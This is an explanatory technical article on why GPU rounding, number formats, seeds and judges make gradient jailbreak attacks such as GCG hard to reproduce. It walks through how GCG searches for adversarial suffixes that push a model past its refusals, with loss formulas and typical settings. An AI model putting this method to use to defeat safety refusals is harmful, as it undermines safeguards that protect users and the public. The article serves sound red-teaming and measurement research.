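# Nondeterminism in GPU-based gradient attacks on language models and its effect on reproducibility

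## How a gradient attack runs on a GPU, and what it means to reproduce one

A gradient attack on a language model is an automated search for text that makes the model produce an output its developers trained it to refuse. The search needs access to the model's weights because it uses derivatives of the model's output to decide which wording changes to try. Researchers run these attacks on openly available models to test how well the refusals hold, and most report a single percentage, the share of test prompts on which the attack worked. Other researchers then rank attacks and defences by those percentages.

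Gradient attacks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which round every arithmetic result to a limited number of digits. Two laboratories that run the same code with the same random seed, but on different GPUs or with different library versions, can get slightly different numbers from the same model and sometimes a different final attack. Opinions differ on how much this matters. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), in its notes on the reproducibility of a benchmark, lists GPU computation as the only source of randomness for locally run models and calls it "usually negligible". *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox of twelve attacks, says that attacks may give slightly varying results on different hardware even when every seed is fixed. The two statements need not conflict, but to see why, readers need to know what the attack computes and what "the same result"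 can mean.

### From text to a loss

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

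Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard example of a gradient attack on text. GCG leaves the user's request as it stands and appends a suffix, 20 tokens long in their experiments. It then looks for a suffix that makes one particular target continuation likely. The target is only a short affirmative opening to the answer, on the reasoning that a model which has begun to comply will probably carry on. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the whole prompt, suffix included, and $x^\star$ for a target of $H$ tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability:

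$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(x^\star_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n},\,x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

Suppose the target has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole target is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. If the model gave the whole target a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

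Zou and colleagues sum the loss over the target tokens, whereas *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gcg*, from the open-source evaluation framework PandaGuard, averages it, so the loss in the example becomes 0.34. Because the target length is fixed within a run, both versions rank the candidates identically in exact arithmetic. But comparing losses, or gaps between losses, across the two implementations requires multiplying PandaGuard's values by $H$ first.

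### One step of greedy coordinate gradient

Testing every possible change to the suffix is impractical. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) gives about 65,000 possibilities per token for Falcon-7B-instruct, an open model. A 20-token suffix therefore has about 1.3 million single-token variants, and testing each exactly would require a separate pass through the model. GCG instead uses the gradient to shortlist changes and computes exact losses only for a sample from the shortlist.

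The step begins with a matrix that encodes the current suffix. It has one row per suffix position and one column per vocabulary entry, with a 1 in the column of the current token and 0 everywhere else, which is why such an encoding goes by the name "one-hot". One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient of the loss with respect to this matrix. Each entry $g_{i,v}$ is a slope: it estimates how fast the loss would change if a little weight moved onto token $v$ at position $i$. Replacing the current token $x_i$ with $v$ removes a full unit of weight from one column and adds it to another, so the linear estimate of the new loss is

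$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) + g_{i,v} - g_{i,x_i}.$$

The last term is the same for every replacement at a given position. To rank the replacements there, the attack needs only the values $g_{i,v}$, and it keeps the $k$ tokens with the most negative ones:

$$\mathcal{X}_i = \text{Top-}k\left(-\nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})\right)$$

Here $e_{x_i}$ is the row of the one-hot matrix for position $i$. PandaGuard's code first sets the gradient of unwanted tokens, such as non-ASCII ones, to infinity, which keeps them off the list. It also stores the one-hot matrix in the model's number format, often 16-bit, so the gradient is in that format too.

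With $k = 256$ and 20 positions, the shortlists hold 5,120 substitutions in total. For each candidate, the attack picks a position uniformly at random, then one of the 256 tokens listed for that position uniformly at random, and makes that single swap. These draws depend on the random seed. In PandaGuard's code, the random number selects a rank in the list, say the 40th entry, and the attack uses the token at that rank. The same seed therefore gives the same candidates only if the lists are also in the same order.

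Some candidates are unusable in practice because users submit text, not token IDs. When the tokeniser encodes a candidate's text, it may merge two neighbouring tokens into one, and the model would then receive a different sequence from the one the attack tested. Implementations therefore decode each candidate to text, encode it again and discard it if the tokens have changed. The number of remaining candidates varies from step to step as a result.

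The usual filter lets some unreachable sequences through. *AdversariaLLM* reports that earlier implementations check the suffix on its own and so miss merges across the boundary between the suffix and the text around it. Over 3,000 GCG runs, checking the whole conversation caught 2% more unreachable sequences, and 94% of the runs contained at least some. Together with other corrections to tokenisation, this raised the success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, dataset and attack algorithm. Two laboratories whose results differed this much could easily blame the hardware when the cause was a few lines of string-handling code.

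The attack then runs the surviving candidates through the model and computes the exact loss of each. No backward pass is necessary here, but there are hundreds of candidates, and these forward passes take up by far the largest part of the computation. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix:

$$b^\star = \arg\min_b\, \mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{x}^{(b)}_{1:n}\big), \qquad x_{1:n} \leftarrow \tilde{x}^{(b^\star)}_{1:n}$$

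where $\tilde{x}^{(b)}$ is candidate number $b$. In the original algorithm the winner replaces the old suffix even if its loss is higher than before, so the loss can rise between steps. PandaGuard's code keeps a record of every step and returns the suffix with the lowest loss in the whole run.

Model outputs are continuous, and in most computations a tiny error in one stays tiny. But GCG turns these outputs into discrete choices twice in every step, when it orders the shortlists and when it picks the winner.

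The usual settings have changed little since 2023. Zou and colleagues used 512 candidates per step, a top-$k$ of 256 and 500 steps. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a widely available implementation, defaults to the same first two values but only 250 steps. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same three values as nanoGCG. With these settings, an attack on a single test prompt computes up to 128,000 candidate losses and chooses the best candidate 250 times, with each choice depending on the one before. The default seed in nanoGCG is "None", so a user who does not set one will get different candidates on every run, for reasons unrelated to the GPU. The first usage example in nanoGCG's documentation sets 64 candidates and a top-$k$ of 64, so someone who copies it runs a narrower search than someone who relies on the defaults.

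The term "batch size" is confusing because it has two meanings. Zou and colleagues use it for the number of candidates drawn at each step, which the rest of this text calls the search width. In nanoGCG, the parameter `batch_size` is the number of those candidates that go through the model at once, or the chunk size. Reducing the search width weakens the search, while a smaller chunk size should mathematically change nothing, though on a GPU it can alter the rounding. Geisler and colleagues report that limited memory made them run GCG with a batch size of 256 on one model and 160 on others. In Zou and colleagues' usage, this means a narrower search, but a reader used to nanoGCG would take it for a harmless memory setting.

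### Continuous attacks

Other gradient attacks don't use candidates. An embedding-space attack uses gradient descent to move the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model, and the results need not match any real token. The method of Geisler and colleagues falls between GCG and embedding-space attacks. It relaxes each one-hot row into non-negative weights that sum to 1, so a position can hold 70% of one token and 30% of another. Each step moves the weights down the gradient, projects them back so that they again sum to 1, and applies a second projection that pushes the mixture towards fewer tokens. The attack then takes the token with the largest weight at every position, computes the loss of the resulting text, and keeps the best text so far. A rounding error in this attack first shifts the weights slightly, whereas in GCG it either leaves the next suffix unchanged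 or causes a different candidate to be chosen. The relaxed method also makes discrete choices when it picks the top tokens and the best text, but the descent itself continues from the relaxed weights. Geisler and colleagues ran the model in half precision and kept the attack's own weights in 32 bits.

### The GPU and the software stack

A GPU contains many processing units that work in parallel. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Launching a kernel starts many threads, often millions, in groups that NVIDIA calls thread blocks. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* does not guarantee the order in which the blocks run, and requires programmers to write kernels that work in any order.

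That freedom matters only when the blocks combine their results. A reduction turns many numbers into one, such as a sum. Matrix multiplication uses many reductions, because each entry of the product is a sum of many terms. Because the kernel rounds after each addition, the last digits of a sum depend on the order in which it adds the terms.

Between the attack's code and the kernels lie several layers of software, which together make up the software stack:

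- The driver is the software through which programs control the GPU.
- The CUDA Toolkit is NVIDIA's package for GPU programs. It contains a compiler, a runtime, and the CUDA libraries, which supply ready-made kernels for common operations.
- The deep-learning framework, usually PyTorch, translates the model's code into kernel launches and computes the gradients.
- The model library, often Hugging Face's Transformers, supplies the code of each model and the template that wraps a user's message before the model reads it.

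Each layer has its own version number. NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility* explains that a newer driver works with an older toolkit and, under certain conditions, an older driver works with a newer toolkit. NVIDIA's example tool prints the driver and runtime versions separately, so "CUDA 12.8" in a paper may refer to either. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), PyTorch has four interchangeable implementations of attention, the operation by which a model relates tokens to one another. Each adds its terms in a different order, and their results may differ for the same inputs.

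A change in the stack can also alter the input. *AdversariaLLM* mentions templates that insert the current date into the prompt. Two runs a day apart then feed the model different tokens, and making the arithmetic deterministic does not remove that difference.

### Attack success rate and the judge

At the end of the search the researcher gives the finished prompt to the model, lets it write a response, and asks whether the attack worked. The judge is the rule, model or person that decides. If $s_j$ is 1 when the judge counts the attack on prompt $j$ as a success and 0 otherwise, the attack success rate (ASR) over $N$ prompts is

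$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j.$$

The formula is simple, and most of the difficulty is in defining $s_j$. Zou and colleagues used two definitions in one paper. When the target was an exact string, the model had to output that string. When it was a type of behaviour, the model had to make a reasonable attempt at it, which they note may take human judgement to decide. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses a rule that is easier to apply. An attack succeeds if the response contains none of 29 listed phrases, which are mostly apologies and statements of refusal. Under this rule, meaningless text counts as a success, while a fully compliant answer that happens to contain the word "illegal" counts as a failure, so changing one word can reverse the verdict. Many recent studies use a language model as the judge, and the companion package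 to *AdversariaLLM* alone implements 13 judges.

The judge decides whether an attack succeeded from what the model went on to write, without using the loss, which measures only how likely the opening is. A run can therefore end with a lower loss than another and still fail where the other succeeded.

Comparisons also depend on how much computing time each attack gets. Geisler and colleagues report attack success rates on Vicuna of 87% for their method and 83% for GCG after 60 seconds of computation on a particular GPU. GCG completed 0.3 iterations per second in that test. A faster GPU would complete more iterations in 60 seconds, so the success rate could change even without rounding differences.

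*The Great Pretender* (2026) observes that most papers on attacks report ASR as a point estimate, with no range. It suggests that an attack reported at 70% in one paper might score 50% or 85% in a replication solely because of random seeds and inconsistent judges. All four attacks in the study rewrite or resample prompts rather than follow gradients, so its evidence concerns deliberate randomness, not GPU arithmetic.

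### Five levels of agreement

"We reproduced the result" can mean at least five things, listed here from the most to the least demanding as a test of the computation:

1. Bitwise identical numbers: every loss and every gradient entry is equal in every bit.
2. Same trajectory: both runs pass through the same sequence of suffixes from the first step to the last.
3. Same verdict on each prompt: the judge decides every test prompt the same way in both runs.
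4. Same ASR within error: the two rates differ by no more than their statistical uncertainty.
5. Same ranking: the attacks, or the models under attack, come out in the same order.

If all the numbers from the first gradient to the judge's output are bitwise identical, and the random draws match, everything else on the list follows. This is hard to achieve because PyTorch does not guarantee bitwise identical results across its releases, or even between two computations that are mathematically the same. Some narrower guarantees exist. For example, NVIDIA offers a summation routine that returns identical results on different GPUs because it groups and adds the inputs in a fixed structure. But that guarantee covers only one kernel, and an attack uses many.

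Two runs can share a trajectory even if their numerical values are not bit-identical. If the best candidate has a loss of 1.20 and the runner-up 1.31, an error in the fourth decimal place does not change which one is selected. The runs remain on the same trajectory as long as this holds at all 250 steps and the shortlists keep producing the same candidates. nanoGCG returns the suffix and loss from every step, so two laboratories that save this output can find the first step at which their suffixes differ, which they could not do by comparing only final success rates.

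Two runs that follow the same trajectory can still receive different verdicts, because nondeterminism can also enter when the model generates its response and when the judge evaluates it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case that involved no gradient search. Its experiments used a decoding setting that always takes the most likely next token, which should give the same response to the same prompt every time. Over 49 repetitions, some prompts nevertheless succeeded sometimes and failed at other times. The paper tentatively attributes this to the software splitting the models across several GPUs to make them fit, and also mentions the use of a 16-bit number format, but it did not isolate the cause. Conversely, two runs that find quite different suffixes can both succeed on the same prompt, and a table of verdicts would not show that the runs differed.

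Identical verdicts give identical success rates, but equal rates say surprisingly little about the verdicts. Here are two invented runs of one attack on ten prompts:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | 60% |
| Run B | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | 60% |

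Both runs score 60%, but they disagree on four of the ten prompts. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only run A succeeded and $c$ the number on which only run B did. The difference in ASR is $(b-c)/N$, and the share of prompts with different verdicts is $(b+c)/N$. Here $b$ and $c$ are both 2, so the difference in ASR is 0 and the share of different verdicts is 4/10. The runs agree on 60% of prompts, which is only slightly more than the 52% expected on average from two unrelated runs that each succeeded on a random 60% of prompts (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

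A replication can reproduce the ranking of two attacks without reproducing their success rates, or closely match the rates but reverse the ranking. Suppose one laboratory measures success rates of 62% for attack X and 50% for attack Y, and another measures 52% and 40%. Both rates are ten points lower in the second laboratory, but X still ranks first. If the first laboratory had instead measured 62% and 60%, and the second 60% and 62%, each rate would have differed by only two points, probably well within its error, but Y would have ranked first in the second laboratory.

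The disagreement between the two works mentioned at the beginning now looks smaller. *AdversariaLLM* is about the attack run itself, where a different suffix at step 30 already counts as a difference. The remark in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* is about success rates. Its only figure, a difference in ASR of at most 1% to 3%, applies to models queried through an outside service. For local models it gives no number, only the word "negligible". Even a small difference in ASR would not show that individual results are stable. On a hundred prompts, a gap of one percentage point could come from one changed verdict, or from forty-one if twenty-one changed one way and twenty the other.

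## Rounding and numerical precision

When two runs share their code, seed, prompt and weights, the first difference between them comes from rounding. The size of that difference depends mainly on the number format the model computes in. Researchers usually run open models in a 16-bit format, which takes half the memory of a 32-bit format but makes each rounding error thousands of times larger.

### Number formats

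A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Apart from special cases such as zero, its value is

$$(-1)^s \times (1+f) \times 2^{e}$$

where $s$ is 0 or 1, $f$ is a fraction from 0 up to but not including 1, and $e$ is a whole number. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the fraction bits determine how close together neighbouring numbers lie. With $p$ fraction bits, the numbers from $2^e$ to $2^{e+1}$ are $2^{e-p}$ apart, so the spacing doubles at every power of two.

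| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Spacing between 1 and 2 | Spacing between 256 and 512 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.25 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.25 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 2 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | 32 | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 64 | 57,344 |

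Each format also has one sign bit. TF32 is used only inside matrix multiplications on NVIDIA GPUs. The program stores its numbers in FP32, and the hardware drops 13 fraction bits before multiplying them. PyTorch lets users turn TF32 on or off, so a run that a paper describes as FP32 may have multiplied numbers with only as many fraction bits as FP16 has.

FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats, but FP16 has steps eight times finer and a much narrower range, while BF16 covers about the same range as FP32. In FP16, any value with a magnitude below about 0.00000003 rounds to zero. This can matter for gradients, which are often tiny. If many entries become zero, the attack can no longer rank them. Floating-point error was already a concern in attacks on image classifiers. Yu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point*, proposed a loss function to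 reduce its effect.

### The order of addition

In exact arithmetic the order of a sum makes no difference. In BF16 it can. The numbers just above 256 are 2 apart, so 257 does not exist in this format. It lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for halfway cases, which picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0, gives 256. Therefore

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.$$

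Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that regrouping the terms can change the result. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 is not representable and rounds to 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. FP16 and FP32 can represent 257, so both groupings give 258. Higher precision makes such cases rarer but does not eliminate them. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders and get different last bits in both BF16 and FP32. With 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, the order matters only in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to the next representable value above 1. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is too small to change it.

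GPU kernels usually keep more precision than these examples do. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* that a matrix multiplication may take low-precision inputs and still add up the products in a higher precision, often FP32. The BF16 example applies directly where the software adds numbers it has already rounded to BF16, for instance when it adds a layer's output to its input. When a matrix multiplication adds in FP32, a different order of addition changes only the last digits of the sum, which the kernel then rounds to BF16.

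Changing the GPU, the number of GPUs or the batch size can change the order in which the software adds numbers, which can slightly change an FP32 sum. The final rounding to BF16 usually removes this difference but occasionally makes it much larger. For example, the FP32 sums 1.0039061 and 1.0039064 lie on either side of the halfway point between the BF16 numbers 1 and 1.0078125, so one rounds to 1 and the other to 1.0078125. If a change of order typically shifts a sum by 0.0000005, about one sum in 15,600 will cross a halfway point. A layer that produces 4,096 numbers for each of 100 tokens computes 409,600 sums, so about 26 of its outputs would change by a full BF16 step, and every later layer would compute from those outputs.

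### What precision does to a loss

Between 1.50 and 1.60, a BF16 loss can take only 13 values: 1.5, 1.5078125, 1.515625 and so on up to 1.59375. FP16 has 103 values in this range and FP32 has about 839,000. If all 512 candidates in a step of GCG had losses in this range, at least 40 of them would share one value in BF16, and at least five would in FP16. In FP32, if the losses were distributed uniformly at random over the range, only about one step in seven would contain a tie.

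A tie affects which candidate wins only if it involves the lowest loss. Suppose the three best candidates have exact losses of 1.5010, 1.5022 and 1.5035. BF16 rounds all three to 1.5, so the attack must pick one by something unrelated to the loss, such as position in the list. FP16 gives them three different values. BF16 numbers get closer together as the attack lowers the loss, and those between 0.5 and 1 are only 0.0039 apart. Summing the loss over the target tokens, as Zou and colleagues do, does not avoid ties. With 20 target tokens, an average of 1.5 becomes a sum of 30, and BF16 numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, or 0.00625 per token.

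The shortlists can also contain ties when the gradient is in BF16, which has 128 values between consecutive powers of two. If 1,000 tokens had gradient entries between −1 and −0.5 at one position, an average of about eight tokens would share each value.

PyTorch's cross-entropy function returns a loss in the same format as the logits it receives, unless the user has turned on automatic mixed precision, which sets a format for each operation. The 13-value example therefore applies when the model computes in BF16 and nothing converts the logits before the loss. The usage example in nanoGCG's documentation loads the model in FP16, so without a conversion there would be 103 values instead of 13.

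The model library may itself convert logits to 32 bits. SemanticDiff's *Reducing memory usage* shows a change to Transformers that, according to its description, limits this conversion to training, with exceptions for some models and a transition period. An attack that did not count as training could therefore receive 32-bit logits from one release and 16-bit logits from another, with no change to its own code.

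A researcher can check the numerical precision of the loss from a record of the losses alone. Every BF16 number between 1 and 2 is a multiple of 1/128, so if multiplying the saved losses in that range by 128 always gives whole numbers, the loss was in BF16. For FP16 the factor is 1,024. PandaGuard's code converts the lowest loss to an ordinary Python number before saving it, which keeps all the digits this test needs.

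Converting the logits to FP32 removes most exact ties, but it cannot restore digits already lost to rounding. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the last matrix multiplication produces BF16 logits of that size, two candidates whose exact logits for a target token are 19.95 and 20.05 both get 20. If the exact logits are 20.05 and 20.07, they round to 20 and 20.125, so a difference of 0.02 becomes 0.125. The loss combines the effects of many logits, so the final FP32 losses will rarely be equal, but their order can still be wrong. The saved losses would show about seven digits, of which only the first one or two would be reliable.

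### Noise and a different function

A number format determines how far a result can move when the order of addition changes. It also determines which function the attack minimises. Write $\mathcal{L}_{q,o}(x)$ for the loss that a computer obtains for prompt $x$ in format $q$ with order of addition $o$. The two effects are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{q,o}(x)-\mathcal{L}_{q,o'}(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{L}_{q,o}(x)-\mathcal{L}_{q',o}(x).$$

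Two laboratories that both use BF16 can get different results on different GPUs. Neither result is more correct, and a higher-precision format makes the difference smaller. Results can also differ between BF16 and FP32 on the same machine, even if every run in each format is bitwise identical. Repeating the runs does not average out this second difference, because an attack in BF16 minimizes a slightly different function than it would in FP32.

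Quantised weights belong with the right-hand difference. Quantisation replaces each weight $w$ by a whole number $n$ times a scale $c$ that a group of weights shares:

$$w \approx c\,n, \qquad n = \text{round}(w/c).$$

With 8-bit integers, $n$ usually runs from −127 to 127. If the largest weight in a group is 0.635, the scale is 0.005, and a weight of 0.0123 becomes 0.010. That error is the same on every run and every GPU, so a laboratory that attacks an 8-bit copy is attacking a different model from the original, even if both have the same name. Arithmetic on the rounded weights then adds rounding noise.

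Such a change can have almost no effect on an overall score. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, ran LLaDA, a model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words, in INT8 (8-bit integers), BF16 and FP16. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, its accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.23 percentage points across the formats. Yet the paper includes questions on which the INT8 version chose a different wrong answer from the other two, a difference that doesn't affect accuracy.

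### How much results vary in each format

The most detailed measurements of the noise are in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS), which tested four models on ordinary question answering, with no attacks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which write out long chains of reasoning, could use up to 32,768 tokens per response. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a limit of 2,048. The tasks were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

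Yuan and colleagues ran each model on each problem in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (NVIDIA L40S or A100), two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32). The model always took the most likely next token, so in exact arithmetic all 12 responses would have been the same. They repeated all 12 configurations in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations in the order BF16 / FP16 / FP32, with accuracy in percentage points and response length in tokens.

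| Model | Accuracy, AIME'24 | Length, AIME'24 | Accuracy, MATH500 | Length, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 2,774 / 2,090 / 139 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 | 4,015 / 2,518 / 146 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 53 / 15 / 0 |
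| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 | 124 / 41 / 3 |

The "9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract comes from the 9.15 in the first row. This is a standard deviation on 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so it corresponds to fewer than three problems. The same model's accuracy varied by about one point on the 500 problems of MATH500. Standard deviations on LiveCodeBench ranged from 0.40 to 2.31 points in BF16 and did not exceed 0.78 in FP32.

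The responses varied far more than the accuracy. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, the 12 responses were not all identical on 99.6% of problems in BF16 and 86% in FP16. For FP32, the paper gives 2.2% in its text and 5.8% in an appendix. On average, the responses first differed after 65 tokens in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32. Long responses can diverge even in FP32, as R1-Distill-Llama-8B's did on 30% of the hard programming problems.

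In one of the paper's examples, the two most likely next words in a BF16 run were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another run, both had just under 46.7% and "have" ranked first. The first run's probabilities imply logits that differ by 0.125, exactly the BF16 spacing for numbers between 16 and 32. A shift of one step in a logit would therefore be enough to explain the change.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how much the probability of the top token varied before the responses diverged. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, the standard deviation was 0.0039 in BF16 and 0.00055 in FP16 on A100s, and 0.0036 and 0.00051 on L40S GPUs. Across the four models on this benchmark, the probability varied about seven to eight and a half times as much in BF16 as in FP16. Rounding noise would produce a ratio like this, since BF16 steps are eight times as wide as FP16 steps, though the match is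 only approximate because the BF16 averages cover fewer tokens. Changing the GPU changed the variation by less than 10% here, and increasing the batch size from 8 to 32 reduced it by a similar amount.

Random sampling hides some of this noise. With 64 sampled responses to each AIME'24 problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy had a standard deviation across six configurations of 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 points in FP32, although FP32 results usually vary less. The paper attributes this reversal to the small number of problems.

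Running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. To reduce the memory needed, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the multiplication that uses it, so that all the arithmetic is in FP32. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, or roughly 1.3 times the memory of BF16. It does as much arithmetic as full FP32, so much of the extra time presumably remains. When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was tested on A100s in six configurations, its accuracy on AIME'24 was 43.3% every time with LayerCast and with FP32, but ranged from 36.7% to 53.3% in BF16. On MATH500, the standard deviations were 0.11 points with LayerCast, 0.13 in FP32 and 1.14 in BF16.

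Converting a BF16 number to FP32 loses nothing, so if a model's published weights are in BF16, LayerCast and full FP32 work with the same weight values. Using LayerCast in a gradient attack would still take some work, because Yuan and colleagues released it as an addition to vLLM, a program for generating text quickly, and an attack also needs a backward pass.

### From generating text to searching for a suffix

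These results carry over to one part of an attack, the forward pass that scores a candidate. It uses the same kinds of kernels as the forward pass that generates a response, so a change of GPU should cause errors of a similar size. If a target token has probability $p$ and rounding changes it by $\delta$, its loss changes by about $\delta/p$. For a token with a probability of 0.8, the A100 figures above give a loss change of about 0.005 in BF16 and 0.0007 in FP16. The BF16 error could easily reverse the order of two candidates with losses of 1.200 and 1.203. The estimate is rough because Yuan and colleagues measured tokens that were likely under the model, while an attack often starts from target tokens with very low probability.

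The study cannot show how often a search would end differently, because that depends on how close the two best candidates are at each step, which cannot be inferred from competing words in a response. Yuan and colleagues also did not compute gradients, so they have no data on how rounding affects the shortlists. Moreover, a changed word in a response stays there and influences everything that follows, whereas an attack can replace a changed suffix token at a later step. The accuracy figures for AIME'24 therefore cannot be converted into an expected difference in attack success rate.

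### Gradient attacks in more than one format

A direct test would run the same attack on the same prompts in BF16, FP16 and FP32, with everything else fixed. No published study appears to have done this for ordinary GCG and compared the success rates. The closest is *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), which ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in BF16 and quantised to INT8. It counted a prompt as a success if the suffix from any step worked. With the same chat template and the same filter for unusable tokens, the attack succeeded on 77% of prompts in BF16 and 71% in INT8. The paper attributes a 14% loss to quantisation, but that figure comes from comparing the INT8 result with an 85% success rate for a different template, so only six of the 14 points can be due to the number format.

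A six-point gap is weak evidence. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts are compatible with a true rate from 41.7% to 58.3%. The gap could be a real effect of attacking a different model, or it could be chance, and one run in each format is not enough to tell which. In the same table, removing the system message lowered the success rate from 77% to 47%.

In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found inputs that a model refuses in one numerical format and answers in another. Two copies of the model in the same format gave bitwise identical outputs.

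The clearest figures come from speech recognition. Pizarro and colleagues trained four types of speech recogniser, each separately in FP32, FP16 and BF16, and used gradient attacks to alter recordings so that the recogniser would transcribe them as a sentence the attacker chose. For each model and attack, they made 100 altered recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English. When the recogniser ran in the format used for the attack, at most eight of the 100 failed to produce the exact target sentence, and usually none did. When it ran in a different format, between seven and 98 failed. The format mattered much less for unaltered speech. The share of wrongly transcribed words hardly changed for most of the models, although for one it doubled from 2.9% to 5.8% in BF16.

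These failure rates may not apply to language models, because a recording can change by tiny amounts and a text suffix cannot. Pizarro and colleagues also tested saved recordings in a new format without repeating the search in that format. A laboratory runs the same kind of test when it downloads another group's suffixes and uses them in a different format. Even if many of those suffixes fail, the attack may still reach its original success rate when the laboratory reruns the search in its own format.

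## Different results from the same machine and settings

Running the same attack twice on one machine, with the same software and number format, can still produce two different suffixes. Either the attack drew different random numbers, or the GPU added the same numbers in a different order. Fixing the random seed makes the attack draw the same random numbers, but the GPU can still add in a different order.

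### Seeds and random draws

With nanoGCG's default settings, an attack on one prompt generates 128,000 candidates. It randomly chooses a position and a rank in the shortlist for each one, which adds up to 256,000 random choices. The default starting suffix is fixed, with the letter "x" repeated 20 times. Optional features can add more random choices, as can generating and judging a response afterward.

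A random number generator turns a seed into a fixed sequence of numbers, so two runs with the same seed make the same random choices only if they use up the sequence at the same rate. Suppose a researcher leaves nanoGCG's seed at its documented default, "None", and seeds PyTorch once at the top of a script that attacks 100 prompts in turn. The researcher also turns on early stopping, which ends an attack when the target becomes the model's most likely output. If a rounding difference makes the first attack stop at step 181 instead of step 180, all 99 later attacks get different random numbers. Setting the seed again before each prompt prevents this.

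Setting one seed may not seed every random number generator in a program. `torch.manual_seed` seeds PyTorch's generators on the CPU and GPU, but Python and the numerical library NumPy have their own generators. According to PyTorch's documentation, some NumPy code also creates separate generator objects, which the global NumPy seed does not affect.

### How the order of addition can change

When many thread blocks each compute part of a sum, the simplest way to combine the parts is for each block to add its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. These additions are atomic, meaning the hardware completes each one without interruption, so no part is lost when two blocks write at once. However, the order of the additions depends on which block finishes first, so the rounded total can differ between runs.

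Most kernels don't need atomic additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives two reasons. If the GPU has many independent sums to compute, each block can compute a whole sum by itself. If it has only a few, the blocks can compute partial sums and combine them in a fixed order.

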